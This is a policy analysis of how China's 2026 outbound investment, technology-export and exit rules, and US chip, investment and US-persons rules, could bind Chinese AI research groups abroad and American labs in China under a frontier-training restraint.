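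China has a much weaker hold on the group's foreign leader. It can stop foreigners from leaving the country, and in July 2025 its foreign ministry confirmed that Chenyue Mao, an American banker at Wells Fargo, could not leave because of a criminal case. Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China after that. But the leader would first have to travel to China, and after Manus a cautious person would join meetings by video. A Chinese citizen leading the same group, or an American with parents in Wuhan, would have more to fear.

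Holding the leader might not stop the work. The rest of Manus's team carried on in Singapore for months without Xiao and Ji, and by June the company's revenue was running at about $500 million a year, five times the rate when Meta bought it, according to figures from The Information reported by AsiaOne. Revenue is a poor measure of research, and a team cut off from ByteDance's computing power would struggle more than Manus's team, which still had Meta behind it. Still, pressure on two founders was enough to reverse a sale that needed their cooperation, and research by a hundred other people depends much less on the cooperation of its leaders.

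If the Seattle leader resigned and joined Meta, Beijing could hardly repeat the Manus order, because Meta could not hand back an employee the way it could sell back shares. Washington State, unlike California, has let employers enforce noncompete agreements against well-paid staff, generally for up to 18 months, so ByteDance might delay the move. Beijing could instead threaten Meta's advertising revenue, but it would have to make a new threat for each researcher and each new employer, and companies like Anthropic earn little or nothing in China.

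The Manus case may also have encouraged future founders to keep further away from China. The South China Morning Post had earlier reported that Beijing might be worried about other AI companies copying the move to Singapore. A founder trying to avoid the same outcome would incorporate abroad from the first day, hire there and stay out of China. Beijing would then have no Chinese origin to cite and no one within its borders to question.

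## China's 2026 rules on investment abroad, technology exports and travel

Five weeks after China ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal, the State Council, China's cabinet, published Order No. 837, a regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. New rules on leaving the country followed in September, and draft export controls on AI technology in October. None of them limits how capable a model may be. But if Beijing wanted a restraint on frontier AI to bind ByteDance's group in San Jose or Huawei's in Munich, it would probably start with these rules, because it would not need the legislature to pass a new law.

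### Who counts as an investor

Article 2 of Order No. 837 covers companies, other organisations and individual residents "within China". They make an outbound investment when they contribute assets, equity, financing or guarantees and so acquire, directly or indirectly, ownership, control or management rights over a business or assets abroad. Individuals are covered based on residence rather than citizenship, so the definition excludes a Chinese citizen who has settled in Singapore. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) suggests that a foreign founder who regularly visits China to run a business there could be covered.

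The rules clearly cover Huawei. According to its annual reports, the group's parent is Huawei Investment & Holding, a Shenzhen company that employees own through a trade union committee, except for a stake of less than 1% held by the founder, Ren Zhengfei. Money the parent sends to the Munich centre is an outbound investment on any reading of the rules. Article 33 extends the rules to reinvestment, so they would also apply if one of Huawei's European companies used its own profits to open another laboratory.

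ByteDance is different because its parent is in the Cayman Islands. In the TikTok litigation, it told American courts that global institutional investors owned about 58% of that parent, and that Zhang Yiming and the employees split the rest about equally. The Chinese and American businesses are both under this parent, so the Beijing operating company does not own the California one. Profits can leave China as a dividend to a foreign shareholder and reach San Jose as an investment by a Cayman company, so on paper no investor in China has invested abroad. Zhang might have counted as an investor in China if he had not moved to Singapore.

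Alibaba's annual reports to American regulators describe a similar structure. The listed Cayman parent owns the Chinese businesses through companies in Hong Kong and elsewhere, and controls some others by contract. The parent can own a research company in Singapore without passing money through Hangzhou.

The regulation could be read to cover both firms. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) argues that moving Chinese technology into a Cayman or Singapore company is itself an outbound investment. On that view, the Beijing company made an outbound investment whenever it gave training code to a foreign affiliate in return for some form of control. Officials could also say that managers in Beijing exercise management rights over the San Jose operation. But Article 2 covers only rights acquired by contributing assets or money, and a manager who only gives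 instructions has not obviously done that. The NDRC ignored this kind of distinction in the Manus case.

Article 32 applies the rules to investments in Hong Kong "with reference to" the regulation, which leaves room for exceptions. A mainland firm therefore cannot avoid the rules by treating Hong Kong as part of the home market and sending money onward from there. The article does not settle whether the rules cover the foreign research companies of ByteDance or Alibaba, which need not have a mainland owner.

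In practice, neither firm is likely to dispute the point with Beijing. The gap would matter more to a foreign government that had accepted a Chinese promise and wanted to know which groups the promise covered. The answer would be clear under Chinese law for Huawei and uncertain for the other two firms.

### Forbidding an investment

Article 11 is the easiest provision to use for a restraint. It lets the NDRC and the commerce ministry, with other departments, decide which outbound investments China encourages, restricts or prohibits. These agencies could prohibit outbound investment in training models above a certain size without changing the regulation.

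Beijing has used such a list effectively before. In August 2017 it restricted investment in foreign hotels, cinemas, property and sports clubs, partly to stop money leaving the country. Spending on them fell sharply, and Wanda and HNA, two conglomerates that had bought many such assets, sold a large part of their holdings. HNA was also short of cash, so the policy was not the only cause of its sales.

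The penalties are better suited to investments in hotels than in laboratories. Under Article 27, the ministries can order a firm to stop a prohibited investment, sell the shares and assets by a deadline and give up any illegal gains. If the firm refuses, they can fine it between 0.5% and 1% of the sum invested, which on a $100 million training run would be at most $1 million. The managers responsible face fines of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000). A ban on new foreign investments for one to three years would hurt Huawei far more than these fines.

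Selling the assets could also defeat the purpose. If Huawei sold its London agents group to an American company, the research would continue with a richer owner and no Chinese limit. Wanda's sale of a building in London did not raise this problem, because Beijing did not mind the building staying open. The Manus buyback avoided it because Chinese investors were ready to take the company over, but they would have little reason to buy a laboratory barred from doing its work.

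Beijing could block such a sale under Article 15, which provides for security reviews of investments abroad that may affect national security, and of later transfers or disposals. Everyone involved must cooperate and obey the decision. Article 28 lets officials confiscate gains, impose fines and order a firm to stop an investment it has already made and dispose of it. If national security is in danger, they can also order "necessary measures" to remove the effect. This phrase is the most likely to cover closing a laboratory and deleting its model weights.

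The review requires a threat to China's national security, and Beijing could decide that a lab breaking a Chinese promise is one. It is harder to predict how officials would run a review. Freshfields noted in June that the ministries had yet to write the detailed rules, including thresholds and deadlines.

Of these provisions, only Article 16 places a duty on the foreign businesses themselves. It requires Chinese investors and the companies they have invested in abroad to maintain systems for compliance, internal control, safety and emergencies. Read broadly, it could require a San Jose laboratory to keep records of its training runs and send them to Beijing, which would give Chinese officials information they now lack. But the regulation sets no specific penalty for violating Article 16, and the article's text is mainly about keeping staff and property safe.

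### Technology that leaves China

Chinese law treats passing technology out of mainland China through trade, investment or cooperation as a technology export, and this includes technical services. The ministries keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists a few technologies that nobody may export and many more that are restricted. To export a restricted technology, a firm must get a letter of intent from the government, which can take 30 working days, before it negotiates in earnest, and then a licence once it has a contract.

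The best-known entry dates from August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The ministries added technology that uses data analysis to recommend personalised information to users. The description fitted TikTok's algorithm closely enough that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell it. ByteDance later cited China's opposition when it argued in American courts that a full sale was impossible. When the two governments settled the matter in September 2025, a Chinese official said the arrangement would include licensing the algorithm.

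The 2020 entry gave Beijing a veto over a sale, but it did not stop ByteDance's engineers in California from working on recommendation systems, because export controls apply only when something leaves China.

The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed the latest additions to China's technology export controls on 16 October 2026. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the outright bans would cover the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Designs for AI chips with stacked components would need an export licence. Because the bans depend on a model's data and users rather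 than its capability, they might not cover a commercial model at the frontier.

The ministry would treat a transaction as an export, rather than a service, if it moved restricted technology from inside China to outside, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Alibaba would be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a customer's servers in Singapore, but not if the customer used it through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the model itself would stay with Alibaba. The draft also does not cover anything that firms have already made public through open release or academic papers. A group abroad could therefore download an open Chinese model and train it further without a licence.

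Under the draft, firms would get a licence almost as soon as they applied for several kinds of export, including open releases of AI technology, computing centres that Chinese firms build and run abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. The automatic licence for joint research would suit Seed particularly well. If an engineer in San Jose opened a restricted training recipe on a server in Beijing, the recipe would probably count as an export, but the firm could get its licence almost immediately. The draft would make such work easier to do legally and give the Chinese government a record of it.

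The consultation closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December, which is unsurprising because the ministries took about six months to settle their previous additions, on battery technology, in 2025. Until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let its owner come under foreign control. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October for open releases and licensing abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives officials information, but the notice does not require exporters to wait for approval.

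### Technology that leaves in people's heads

Article 13 of Order No. 837 bars investors from passing controlled technology abroad by sending technical staff, arranging for people to work in another country, giving guidance across borders or running training there. Many firms had assumed that export controls did not cover advice, but the article largely settles that they do. According to Mayer Brown, some Chinese investors had treated these methods as a legal grey area.

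If the final catalogue listed a method for training very large models, a ByteDance engineer in Beijing could need a licence before moving to Singapore to use it, or before explaining it to the Singapore group on a video call. Freshfields likens this to the American rule on deemed exports, though Article 13 mostly concerns staff and know-how leaving China rather than foreigners acquiring know-how there.

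Freshfields thinks that Article 13 applies to engineers sent abroad even under a licensing deal that involves no investment. But the article begins by referring to investors "conducting outbound investment activities", so a firm could argue that it does not apply to such a deal. The ordinary export rules would probably cover the technology transfer in any case.

Officials can use travel controls without proving that the traveller is carrying any technology. China's exit and entry law already lets the government stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they may endanger national security or interests. A 2023 amendment to the counter-espionage law added a similar power over people who might cause serious harm after leaving. Further exit rules came into force on 15 September 2026.

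Officials also reportedly require some AI staff and their family members to get approval before they travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, and The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Many Chinese civil servants and managers of state companies have long had to hand in theirs. It is unclear how many people at private AI firms now need approval to travel.

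Requiring such approval would make it much harder to move a Beijing laboratory to Singapore, as Manus did in 2025, to escape a restraint. It would have less effect on groups already abroad. A researcher who lives in California does not need permission to stay there, and stricter rules give that person a reason not to visit China.

The controls on families could still matter a great deal. A Chinese citizen in San Jose might stop working on a project if a spouse or parent in Wuhan could not travel until the work ended. Beijing can also pressure citizens through their passports, since foreign employees generally need one to keep a visa. Rights groups have documented Chinese consulates refusing to renew the passports of Uyghurs living abroad. Such pressure would not work on an American colleague, and it would look to the host state like the intimidation that American prosecutors have already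 pursued in other cases. It would also give Chinese researchers a strong reason to change their citizenship.

### Research that begins abroad

Suppose Huawei's Munich centre hired ten more Europeans, rented chips from a French data centre and trained a large model using published methods and its own ideas. The export catalogue and Article 13 would not apply because no technology would have left China, nor would the exit rules, because nobody would have crossed the Chinese border. If the centre sent the finished weights to Shenzhen, China would treat them as a technology import, which it generally welcomes.

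Order No. 837 would apply to money Huawei sent to Munich. But the ministries have not listed model training as a prohibited investment, and security reviewers would need a reason to treat a successful Huawei laboratory as a danger. Under the current rules, Huawei could legally fund model training there.

Beijing could still use the export rules to weaken a group abroad. It could end the automatic licences for joint research and refuse to let Seed's San Jose staff access code held in China. This would damage the group's work, but its members could continue with the knowledge and materials they already had, and Beijing would find them harder to supervise.

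### What Beijing would have to add

These rules lack a control on the research itself. Such a control would need to set a limit, for instance on the computing power used in training, and apply it to work that people in China fund or direct.

The ministries could do much to restrain Huawei by adding such training to the investments prohibited under Article 11. A ban addressed to parent companies in China would not cover ByteDance's San Jose company, because that company and the Beijing company are both subsidiaries of the Cayman parent. A ban on directing the work would suit ByteDance better. If Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed's basic research, gave instructions from Beijing, he would be breaking Chinese law in China, and officials would not have to decide whether the San Jose company was Chinese. The ministries would have to write the rule carefully, though, because ByteDance could have managers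 in Singapore give the instructions instead.

China has already written a rule that applies to its citizens abroad. In October 2025, 商务部's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) restricted exports of technology for mining and processing rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. It treats all Chinese citizens and companies as exporters, wherever they are, along with everyone in China. Exporters also need a licence for an uncontrolled product or service if they know it will substantially help such mining or processing abroad. Beijing suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Washington, so there has been little chance to see it work.

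If officials applied the rule on rare-earth processing to frontier training, a Chinese citizen in San Jose would need permission to help train a model above the limit. The Beijing company would also need permission to offer money, data or accounting services for that training. An American colleague would not need it, so the rule would work well only in groups with many Chinese citizens.

A companion rule from the same month went further and controlled some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* compares it to the American foreign direct product rule, which controls foreign-made goods, including advanced chips, that depend on American technology. By analogy, China could claim authority over any model trained abroad with Chinese methods. But methods leave few traces in a finished model, and after years of shared work it would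 often be impossible to tell whether an idea came from researchers in Beijing or San Jose.

Beijing would also need regular reports from the groups and people able to check those reports. It could require the parent firms to disclose every foreign contract for computing power, but Article 16 is too vague to support that requirement by itself. The ministries would have to write it into the detailed rules that Order No. 837 leaves to them.

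Beijing would not need these rules just to make three large firms obey, because officials can telephone them. In 2021 a state fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing company and a board seat, although ByteDance has said this gives the state no say over its business outside China. Informal orders are quick, but another government can't check them, and a court couldn't either if the firm obeyed only for a while, so a restraint that others are meant to trust would need published rules.

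### Whether Beijing would close the groups

Beijing can close the groups but may not want to, and its public statements don't make clear whether it would. The evidence of its motives comes from how it has treated Chinese AI abroad in general.

Much of that evidence points to fear of leaks. AsiaOne reports that in July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that the commerce ministry wanted to limit the transfer of important training data abroad and keep promising start-ups out of Western hands. A government with these worries might fear that a researcher at a Chinese firm's laboratory in California would resign and take its methods to Google. If China stopped advancing at home, losing the knowledge it already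 had would matter more.

A mutual restraint agreement would strengthen the case for closing the groups abroad. If Washington found a Chinese firm training a model above the limit in Singapore, the agreement might collapse, and Beijing would take the blame for a project it could barely monitor. Keeping the groups would also undermine the limit inside China, because ByteDance and Alibaba would send their best people and largest budgets wherever it did not apply. That would weaken the industry at home, and officials have spent 2026 trying to stop such moves.

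China may also be sincere about safety. If so, it has as much reason to worry about a very capable model escaping human control in Johor as in China.

China would also have reasons to keep the groups as a reserve in case Washington broke the agreement. Building a frontier team takes years, and people lose their skills if they stop. A laboratory in Singapore could keep working, with easier access to American chips than its colleagues in Beijing, and Beijing could say it was keeping its promise because the company would be Singaporean on paper. Closing the groups would also send many of their staff to American competitors. The October draft would give automatic licences both to research done jointly with foreign resources and to Chinese computing centres abroad, which suggests that Beijing values such groups today. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat them under a restraint agreement,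 because the draft's authors did not have one in mind.

Research groups abroad would be useful to Beijing as a reserve only if it could rely on them. Washington could close or take over the San Jose group, or hire its members away, when Beijing most wanted it. The November chip rule also makes rented computing power in Southeast Asia less dependable. A group in Singapore or Zurich would be safer than one in California, but Chinese officials could not be sure that its researchers would come home or keep their results secret.

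Beijing would therefore probably treat the groups differently. Under a mutual restraint with inspections, it would have good reason to close frontier work in the United States, perhaps after calling the Chinese staff home, where the exit rules would keep them. Under a looser or one-sided promise, it might stop the largest training runs and leave the Singapore and European groups to study smaller models, chips and agents. Beijing would give up little and keep the teams together, but it would be unclear how much their work helped a later frontier model, particularly if the limit counted only training runs.

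If the ministries keep the automatic licences for joint research in the final catalogue, that will suggest Beijing still wants these groups to work closely with China.

### When a host state does the policing

Even if Beijing decided to close a group, it might object to another government closing that group. Order No. 837 gives Beijing several ways to retaliate.

Under Article 24, if a foreign state takes discriminatory measures against Chinese investment in breach of international law, Beijing can respond, and it can put the organisations and individuals that helped write or carry out the measures on a countermeasures list. A Singaporean official who drafted a limit that applied only to Chinese laboratories could be put on that list. Article 25 covers foreign companies and people who endanger China's security, break off normal business with Chinese firms in violation of market principles,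 or unreasonably restrict Chinese investors' rights. Beijing can bar them from trading with China, investing there or entering the country, and it can extend these measures to companies they control.

A data centre in Johor might therefore lose its Chinese customers and suppliers if it cut off Seed because Malaysian or American law required it to. Freshfields warns that a foreign company that ends a relationship to comply with a third country's sanctions could face liability under both Order No. 837 and the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

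Beijing has retaliated this way. In July 2026 it placed 14 EU entities on its export control list in response to an EU listing of Chinese companies, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* (2026).

A regulation from April 2026 against improper foreign jurisdiction would matter most for inspections. The justice ministry used it against the EU on 19 August, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin. The EU was investigating JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, under its foreign subsidies law. The ministry found that some of the EU's cross-border methods of investigating Chinese entities amounted to improper jurisdiction.

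An inspection of an AI laboratory could easily lead to a dispute over whether Chinese law lets a firm hand over files kept in China. In April 2024 EU officials searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law forbade this, but in August 2024 an EU judge refused to suspend the demand. Inspectors who wanted to know whether Huawei's Munich centre had helped train a model in Shenzhen would have to ask for the same kind of files. Article 22 of Order No. 837 makes this harder still, because people in China who are under foreign investigation must follow Chinese secrecy, data and export rules before they send evidence abroad, and sometimes need official approval.

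A host state would be safer if it applied the same limit to every laboratory on its soil and kept inspections within its borders. Such a rule would be hard to call discriminatory. Beijing's powers are also discretionary, so it could choose not to use them against a government enforcing a limit China had accepted.

But a host state would want more than the hope that Beijing would hold back, because a dispute over something else could change Beijing's mind. Singapore, for example, would be unlikely to search Seed's offices without China's written consent. China could give that consent under Article 19, which provides for law-enforcement cooperation with other countries under treaties or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. An agreement under that article could list the inspections China accepted, let the firms hand over records from Beijing, and promise that nobody who took part would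 face countermeasures.

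## Microsoft Research Asia and other American laboratories in China

American companies have run research laboratories in China since the 1990s, and Chinese inspectors do not need a foreign government's consent to enter them. An American laboratory in Beijing is roughly the reverse of ByteDance's group in San Jose. If China limited what a laboratory may train, the wording of the limit would determine whether it applied to the Chinese laboratory in California or to the American one in Beijing.

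### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened the best known of these laboratories in 1998. Bill Gates chose Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, to build it, and Microsoft renamed it Microsoft Research Asia a few years later. Its most influential work is probably ResNet, an image-recognition system from 2015. Until then, adding layers to an already deep neural network tended to make it worse. He Kaiming and three colleagues added shortcuts that carried the input of each block of layers forward unchanged, so the block only had to learn a correction. With this design they trained a 152-layer network and won that year's main image-recognition contest. Large language models now use the same kind of shortcut.

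The laboratory also trained many of the people who went on to lead Chinese AI. Wang Jian left for Alibaba in 2008 and founded its cloud business. Li Hang ran Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab before moving to ByteDance, where another alumnus, Ma Wei-Ying, led the AI laboratory from 2017. Senior people at SenseTime and DeepSeek also came from there, according to *Microsoft retreats in China*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. So Microsoft helped build the research staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, the three companies whose groups abroad would be hardest for a Chinese restraint to cover.

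Microsoft Research Asia is fairly small for its reputation. It had a staff of 200, according to a New York Times report of January 2024 reposted in tech4sn's *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). Microsoft's engineering teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou, which work on products such as Bing and Office, employ far more people. In September 2026 Microsoft appointed Zhang Qi to chair its Asia-Pacific research and development group, so the engineering work is evidently continuing. A search-advertising team that Zhang founded earned more than $10 billion in nine years, which helps to explain why.

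Microsoft Research Asia has been spreading out. Its *About us* page lists Samir Mittal as its head and sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. The Singapore site is the newest, and Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) describes its work with the local government, universities and industry.

### What Microsoft keeps out of the laboratory

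Microsoft limits the Beijing laboratory's work more tightly than American law requires. Brad Smith, the company's president, described some of the limits in written answers to the US Senate. According to Smith (2023), the laboratory does not collaborate with Chinese military institutes, take their students as interns, or work with academics at universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist. It also avoids collaborations in China on facial recognition and synthetic media (AI-generated images, sound or video), and Microsoft restricts its work on quantum computing.

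The most important limit for frontier AI is on access to other companies' models. In autumn 2022 Microsoft kept its researchers in China off the small teams testing GPT-4, which its partner OpenAI had not yet released, according to the report that tech4sn reposted. Researchers at the Vancouver branch could use OpenAI's systems and the computing power needed for advanced work.

There is no public evidence that the Beijing laboratory has trained a frontier model, but its researchers have done much to make models cheaper. One project, BitNet, stores each weight in a language model as −1, 0 or +1, whereas ordinary models use 8- or 16-bit numbers. A limit on training runs would not cover this work or Huawei's in Zurich. Smith told the Senate that the laboratory publishes its research, so Chinese companies can use it too.

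### Moving researchers out

Microsoft began to move people before it had decided on the laboratory's future. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was seeking visas to move AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, and The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Brain Drain" MS Withdraws AI Research Center in China* puts the number at 20 to 40. Microsoft disputed the report and said it would staff Vancouver from its laboratories around the world. A researcher in China said colleagues had discussed the risk of harassment by officials, according to The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*.

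Microsoft made a much larger offer in May 2024, mostly to engineers working on machine learning. The South China Morning Post (2024), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it went to 700 to 800 people, while Microsoft told China Daily that it affected only "a small number of employees". The Standard later reported that Microsoft had offered 1,000 leading engineers places in the United States and three other Western countries. About a third accepted. Many of the senior engineers who refused left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

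These numbers come from two unnamed people, and Microsoft has confirmed only that it made offers. They are still some of the best evidence of what happens when a company tries to move AI staff across the Pacific. Two-thirds chose their city over their employer. If Beijing told ByteDance to bring its San Jose researchers to China, the company could move its budget and computers, but probably fewer than a third of the researchers would go, since many of them moved to California by choice and the best-paying AI employers in the world are nearby.

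The Standard reports that Microsoft considered closing the laboratory. It had also considered leaving China in 2023, because some executives thought the political risk was too high for a country that provided 1.5% of worldwide revenue. It stayed partly for the engineers and partly because it profits from selling cloud services to Chinese companies, including ByteDance, that need a Western provider for their business abroad.

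### Closures at IBM, Amazon and elsewhere

Other American companies have gone further. Caixin's *IBM Pulls R&D Units Out of China in Latest Withdrawal* (2024) reports that in August 2024 IBM closed its China Development Lab, which had more than 1,000 employees, and its China Systems Lab, which had 695. Both dated from 1999 and worked on business software and mainframe databases. Reuters' *IBM to close China R&D department, affecting over 1,000 jobs* (2024) reports that IBM confirmed the closure and said its Chinese clients would notice no difference. In 2021 IBM had closed its research laboratory in China, which was more like Microsoft's.

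An IBM executive told staff that the company was closing its Chinese R&D facilities because its infrastructure business had declined, and IBM moved the work to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM shutters China R&D facilities, blaming declining infrastructure business*. IBM's explanation did not mention Washington, but Beijing had been pressing banks and other large customers for a decade to replace American servers and databases, so politics may have caused part of the decline.

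Amazon's cloud division opened an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2018. It specialised in graph neural networks, which learn from the links between things, such as shoppers and the products they buy. It also helped build the Deep Graph Library, a free software package for such models. TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025) describes a small group whose size Amazon never disclosed. In July 2025 Wang Minjie, one of its scientists, wrote on WeChat that the company was dissolving the laboratory because of "strategic adjustments" between China and the United States. Amazon acknowledged only staff cuts, but a source with direct knowledge confirmed the closure in AFP's *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab* (2025). The laboratory had contributed to nearly $1 billion in sales, according to KrASIA's *Amazon shutters Shanghai AI lab*. Those sales make politics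 a more plausible reason for the closure than in IBM's case, although Amazon was also cutting cloud jobs in the United States that month.

Early in 2025, Microsoft closed a Shanghai laboratory for AI and connected devices that was more like Huawei's showroom in Kuala Lumpur than Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory had supported 258 projects with nearly 100 local companies, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Shutters Shanghai Lab In Latest China Pullback*.

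The retreat continued in 2026, mostly outside research. In June Microsoft told between 200 and 400 people on its Azure cloud teams in Beijing and Shanghai that their jobs would end, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Jungco's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China* (2026). Microsoft AI's teams in Shanghai and Suzhou kept their jobs. The largest research closure reported this year is by the Finnish company Nokia, which plans to shut a Hangzhou centre with about 1,600 jobs, according to TechNode's *Nokia reportedly plans Hangzhou R&D center closure, affecting 1,600 jobs* (2026). No American company is publicly known to have closed an AI research laboratory in mainland China since Amazon did, but few such laboratories remain.

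### The rule on American citizens

The Commerce Department requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to anyone in China, including an American company's own laboratory. Its rules on listed technology cover an email from Microsoft in Redmond to its Beijing laboratory, just as they cover one from ByteDance in San Jose to Beijing. The Justice Department's data rule also limits the access a company may give its staff in China to bulk personal data about Americans.

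The US-persons rule is more unusual because it applies to people. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, even if nothing they handle comes from the United States. The rule covers factories making advanced memory chips or logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. "Support" includes delivering equipment, arranging its delivery or servicing it. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under American law or anyone in the United States.

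ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment companies withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, many of them Chinese-born engineers who had made careers in Silicon Valley and then returned. These people had to choose between their work and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen for years, but the company's 2024 annual report lists him as Chinese.

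In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or in certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies. It would not apply to a language-model researcher at Microsoft in Beijing, even if that person were American. American citizens anywhere still may not help Chinese military intelligence, and in May 2025 the department warned that this could include helping to train an AI model.

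Washington could write the same kind of rule for frontier AI and require a licence before any American helped train a large model in China. It would affect few people, because the staff of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and of companies such as DeepSeek are overwhelmingly Chinese. A similar Chinese rule would have much more effect in San Jose, where a good many of ByteDance's researchers are probably Chinese citizens. But as Yin's case shows, a determined person can escape such a rule by changing nationality, and a Chinese engineer with an American green card is already partway to American citizenship.

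### The rule on American money

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, bars certain American investments in Chinese makers of the most advanced chips and quantum computers. It also bars them in developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as genomes. Models trained for military use or mass surveillance are covered at any size. For other models trained with more than 10^23 operations, investors may go ahead but must notify the Treasury within 30 days.

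Under the rule, a foreign company counts as a "controlled foreign entity" if an American company holds more than half the votes in it or on its board. The Treasury regulates the American parent rather than the entity, requiring the parent to take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making an investment that the parent could not make. Microsoft could not avoid the ban by having its Singapore subsidiary buy a stake in a Shanghai model developer, because the Treasury would penalise Microsoft in the United States.

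The Reagan administration addressed its pipeline ban to the subsidiaries, and a Dutch court refused to apply it to one of them, Sensor. A foreign court has much less reason to object to an order addressed to the parent company. China could put a similar duty on ByteDance's managers in Beijing.

The rule also applies to an American company's own laboratory in China. A subsidiary incorporated in China counts as Chinese, even if Microsoft owns all of it, and the rule covers new operations as well as purchases of shares. Buying or leasing a cluster in Beijing for a training run above 10^25 operations would probably be a prohibited investment. The Treasury makes an exception for money that a parent company sends its subsidiary to continue work it was doing before January 2025, but the Beijing laboratory was apparently not training models of that size, so the exception would not cover such a run.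 It is less clear whether the rule would apply if staff in Beijing directed a run on Microsoft's computers in Virginia, because the new assets would not be in China. Export controls would then be the larger obstacle to sending the Beijing staff the weights.

The United States already has something close to a limit on frontier training at American laboratories in China, but its purpose is to slow China down, and it does not restrict what the same companies may train in the United States.

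President Biden created the programme under emergency powers, by an executive order that a later president could have revoked. Congress then put it into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence bill that President Trump signed in December 2025. The act adds hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and extends the programme beyond China to countries including Russia and Iran. It also covers companies outside China that act under Chinese direction or control, which might include a firm like Manus if it moved but kept taking instructions from Beijing. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations.

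### China's hold on American laboratories

China's legal position is much simpler in Beijing than in San Jose because the laboratory is on Chinese territory. China could pass a law capping every training run in the country, and Microsoft would have to obey it. In 2014, inspectors from the market regulator searched Microsoft's offices in four Chinese cities during an antitrust inquiry and copied documents and emails. The laboratory's managers and most of its researchers live in China, and officials could stop them from leaving. China's technology export rules also depend on where the technology was developed, so Microsoft could need a Chinese licence to send a listed training method from Beijing to Redmond.

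Microsoft has some room to refuse Chinese government requests. Smith told the Senate that Chinese law enforcement made 25 legal requests for customer data between January 2021 and December 2022, and that Microsoft rejected all of them. Those requests did not concern research, and Microsoft judged whether each was valid under its own procedures. An order to stop a training run would be hard to reject in the same way.

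Complying with American rules can also put the laboratory in trouble with the Chinese government, which sees a refusal to work with blacklisted universities as applying foreign law in China. Trivium China (2025), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, noted signs that Microsoft was quietly tightening its compliance with American sanctions, and warned that Beijing could retaliate if it objected.

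| | American laboratory in China | Chinese laboratory in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Home law and subsidiaries | American parents must stop the foreign companies they control from making banned investments. New frontier training in China is probably among them. | Order No. 837 covers money from mainland parents. It clearly covers Huawei, but its application to ByteDance and Alibaba is uncertain. Beijing can also give informal orders. |
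| Home law and citizens | Americans need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, with a large exemption for staff of American and allied companies. No such rule covers frontier training. | No rule on AI. A 2025 rule on rare earths covered Chinese citizens abroad, but Beijing soon suspended it. Travel controls and pressure on relatives also give Beijing influence. |
| Technology sent out by the home state | Chips and listed know-how need a licence, even for a company's own staff. Ordinary training code does not. | The draft of October 2026 would control some AI technology but license joint research automatically. |
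| The host's grip | China can inspect, close or limit the laboratory, and can stop its staff from leaving. | The United States can inspect, control visas and pass a law against the owner, but the owner can fight it in court. |

### Two ways to write the limit

If China alone restrained frontier AI, a rule based on territory would bind Microsoft's Beijing laboratory but not ByteDance's staff in San Jose. A rule based on who controls the company would stop ByteDance's work in San Jose, but Chinese law would then allow Microsoft, which is run from Redmond, to train any model in Beijing.

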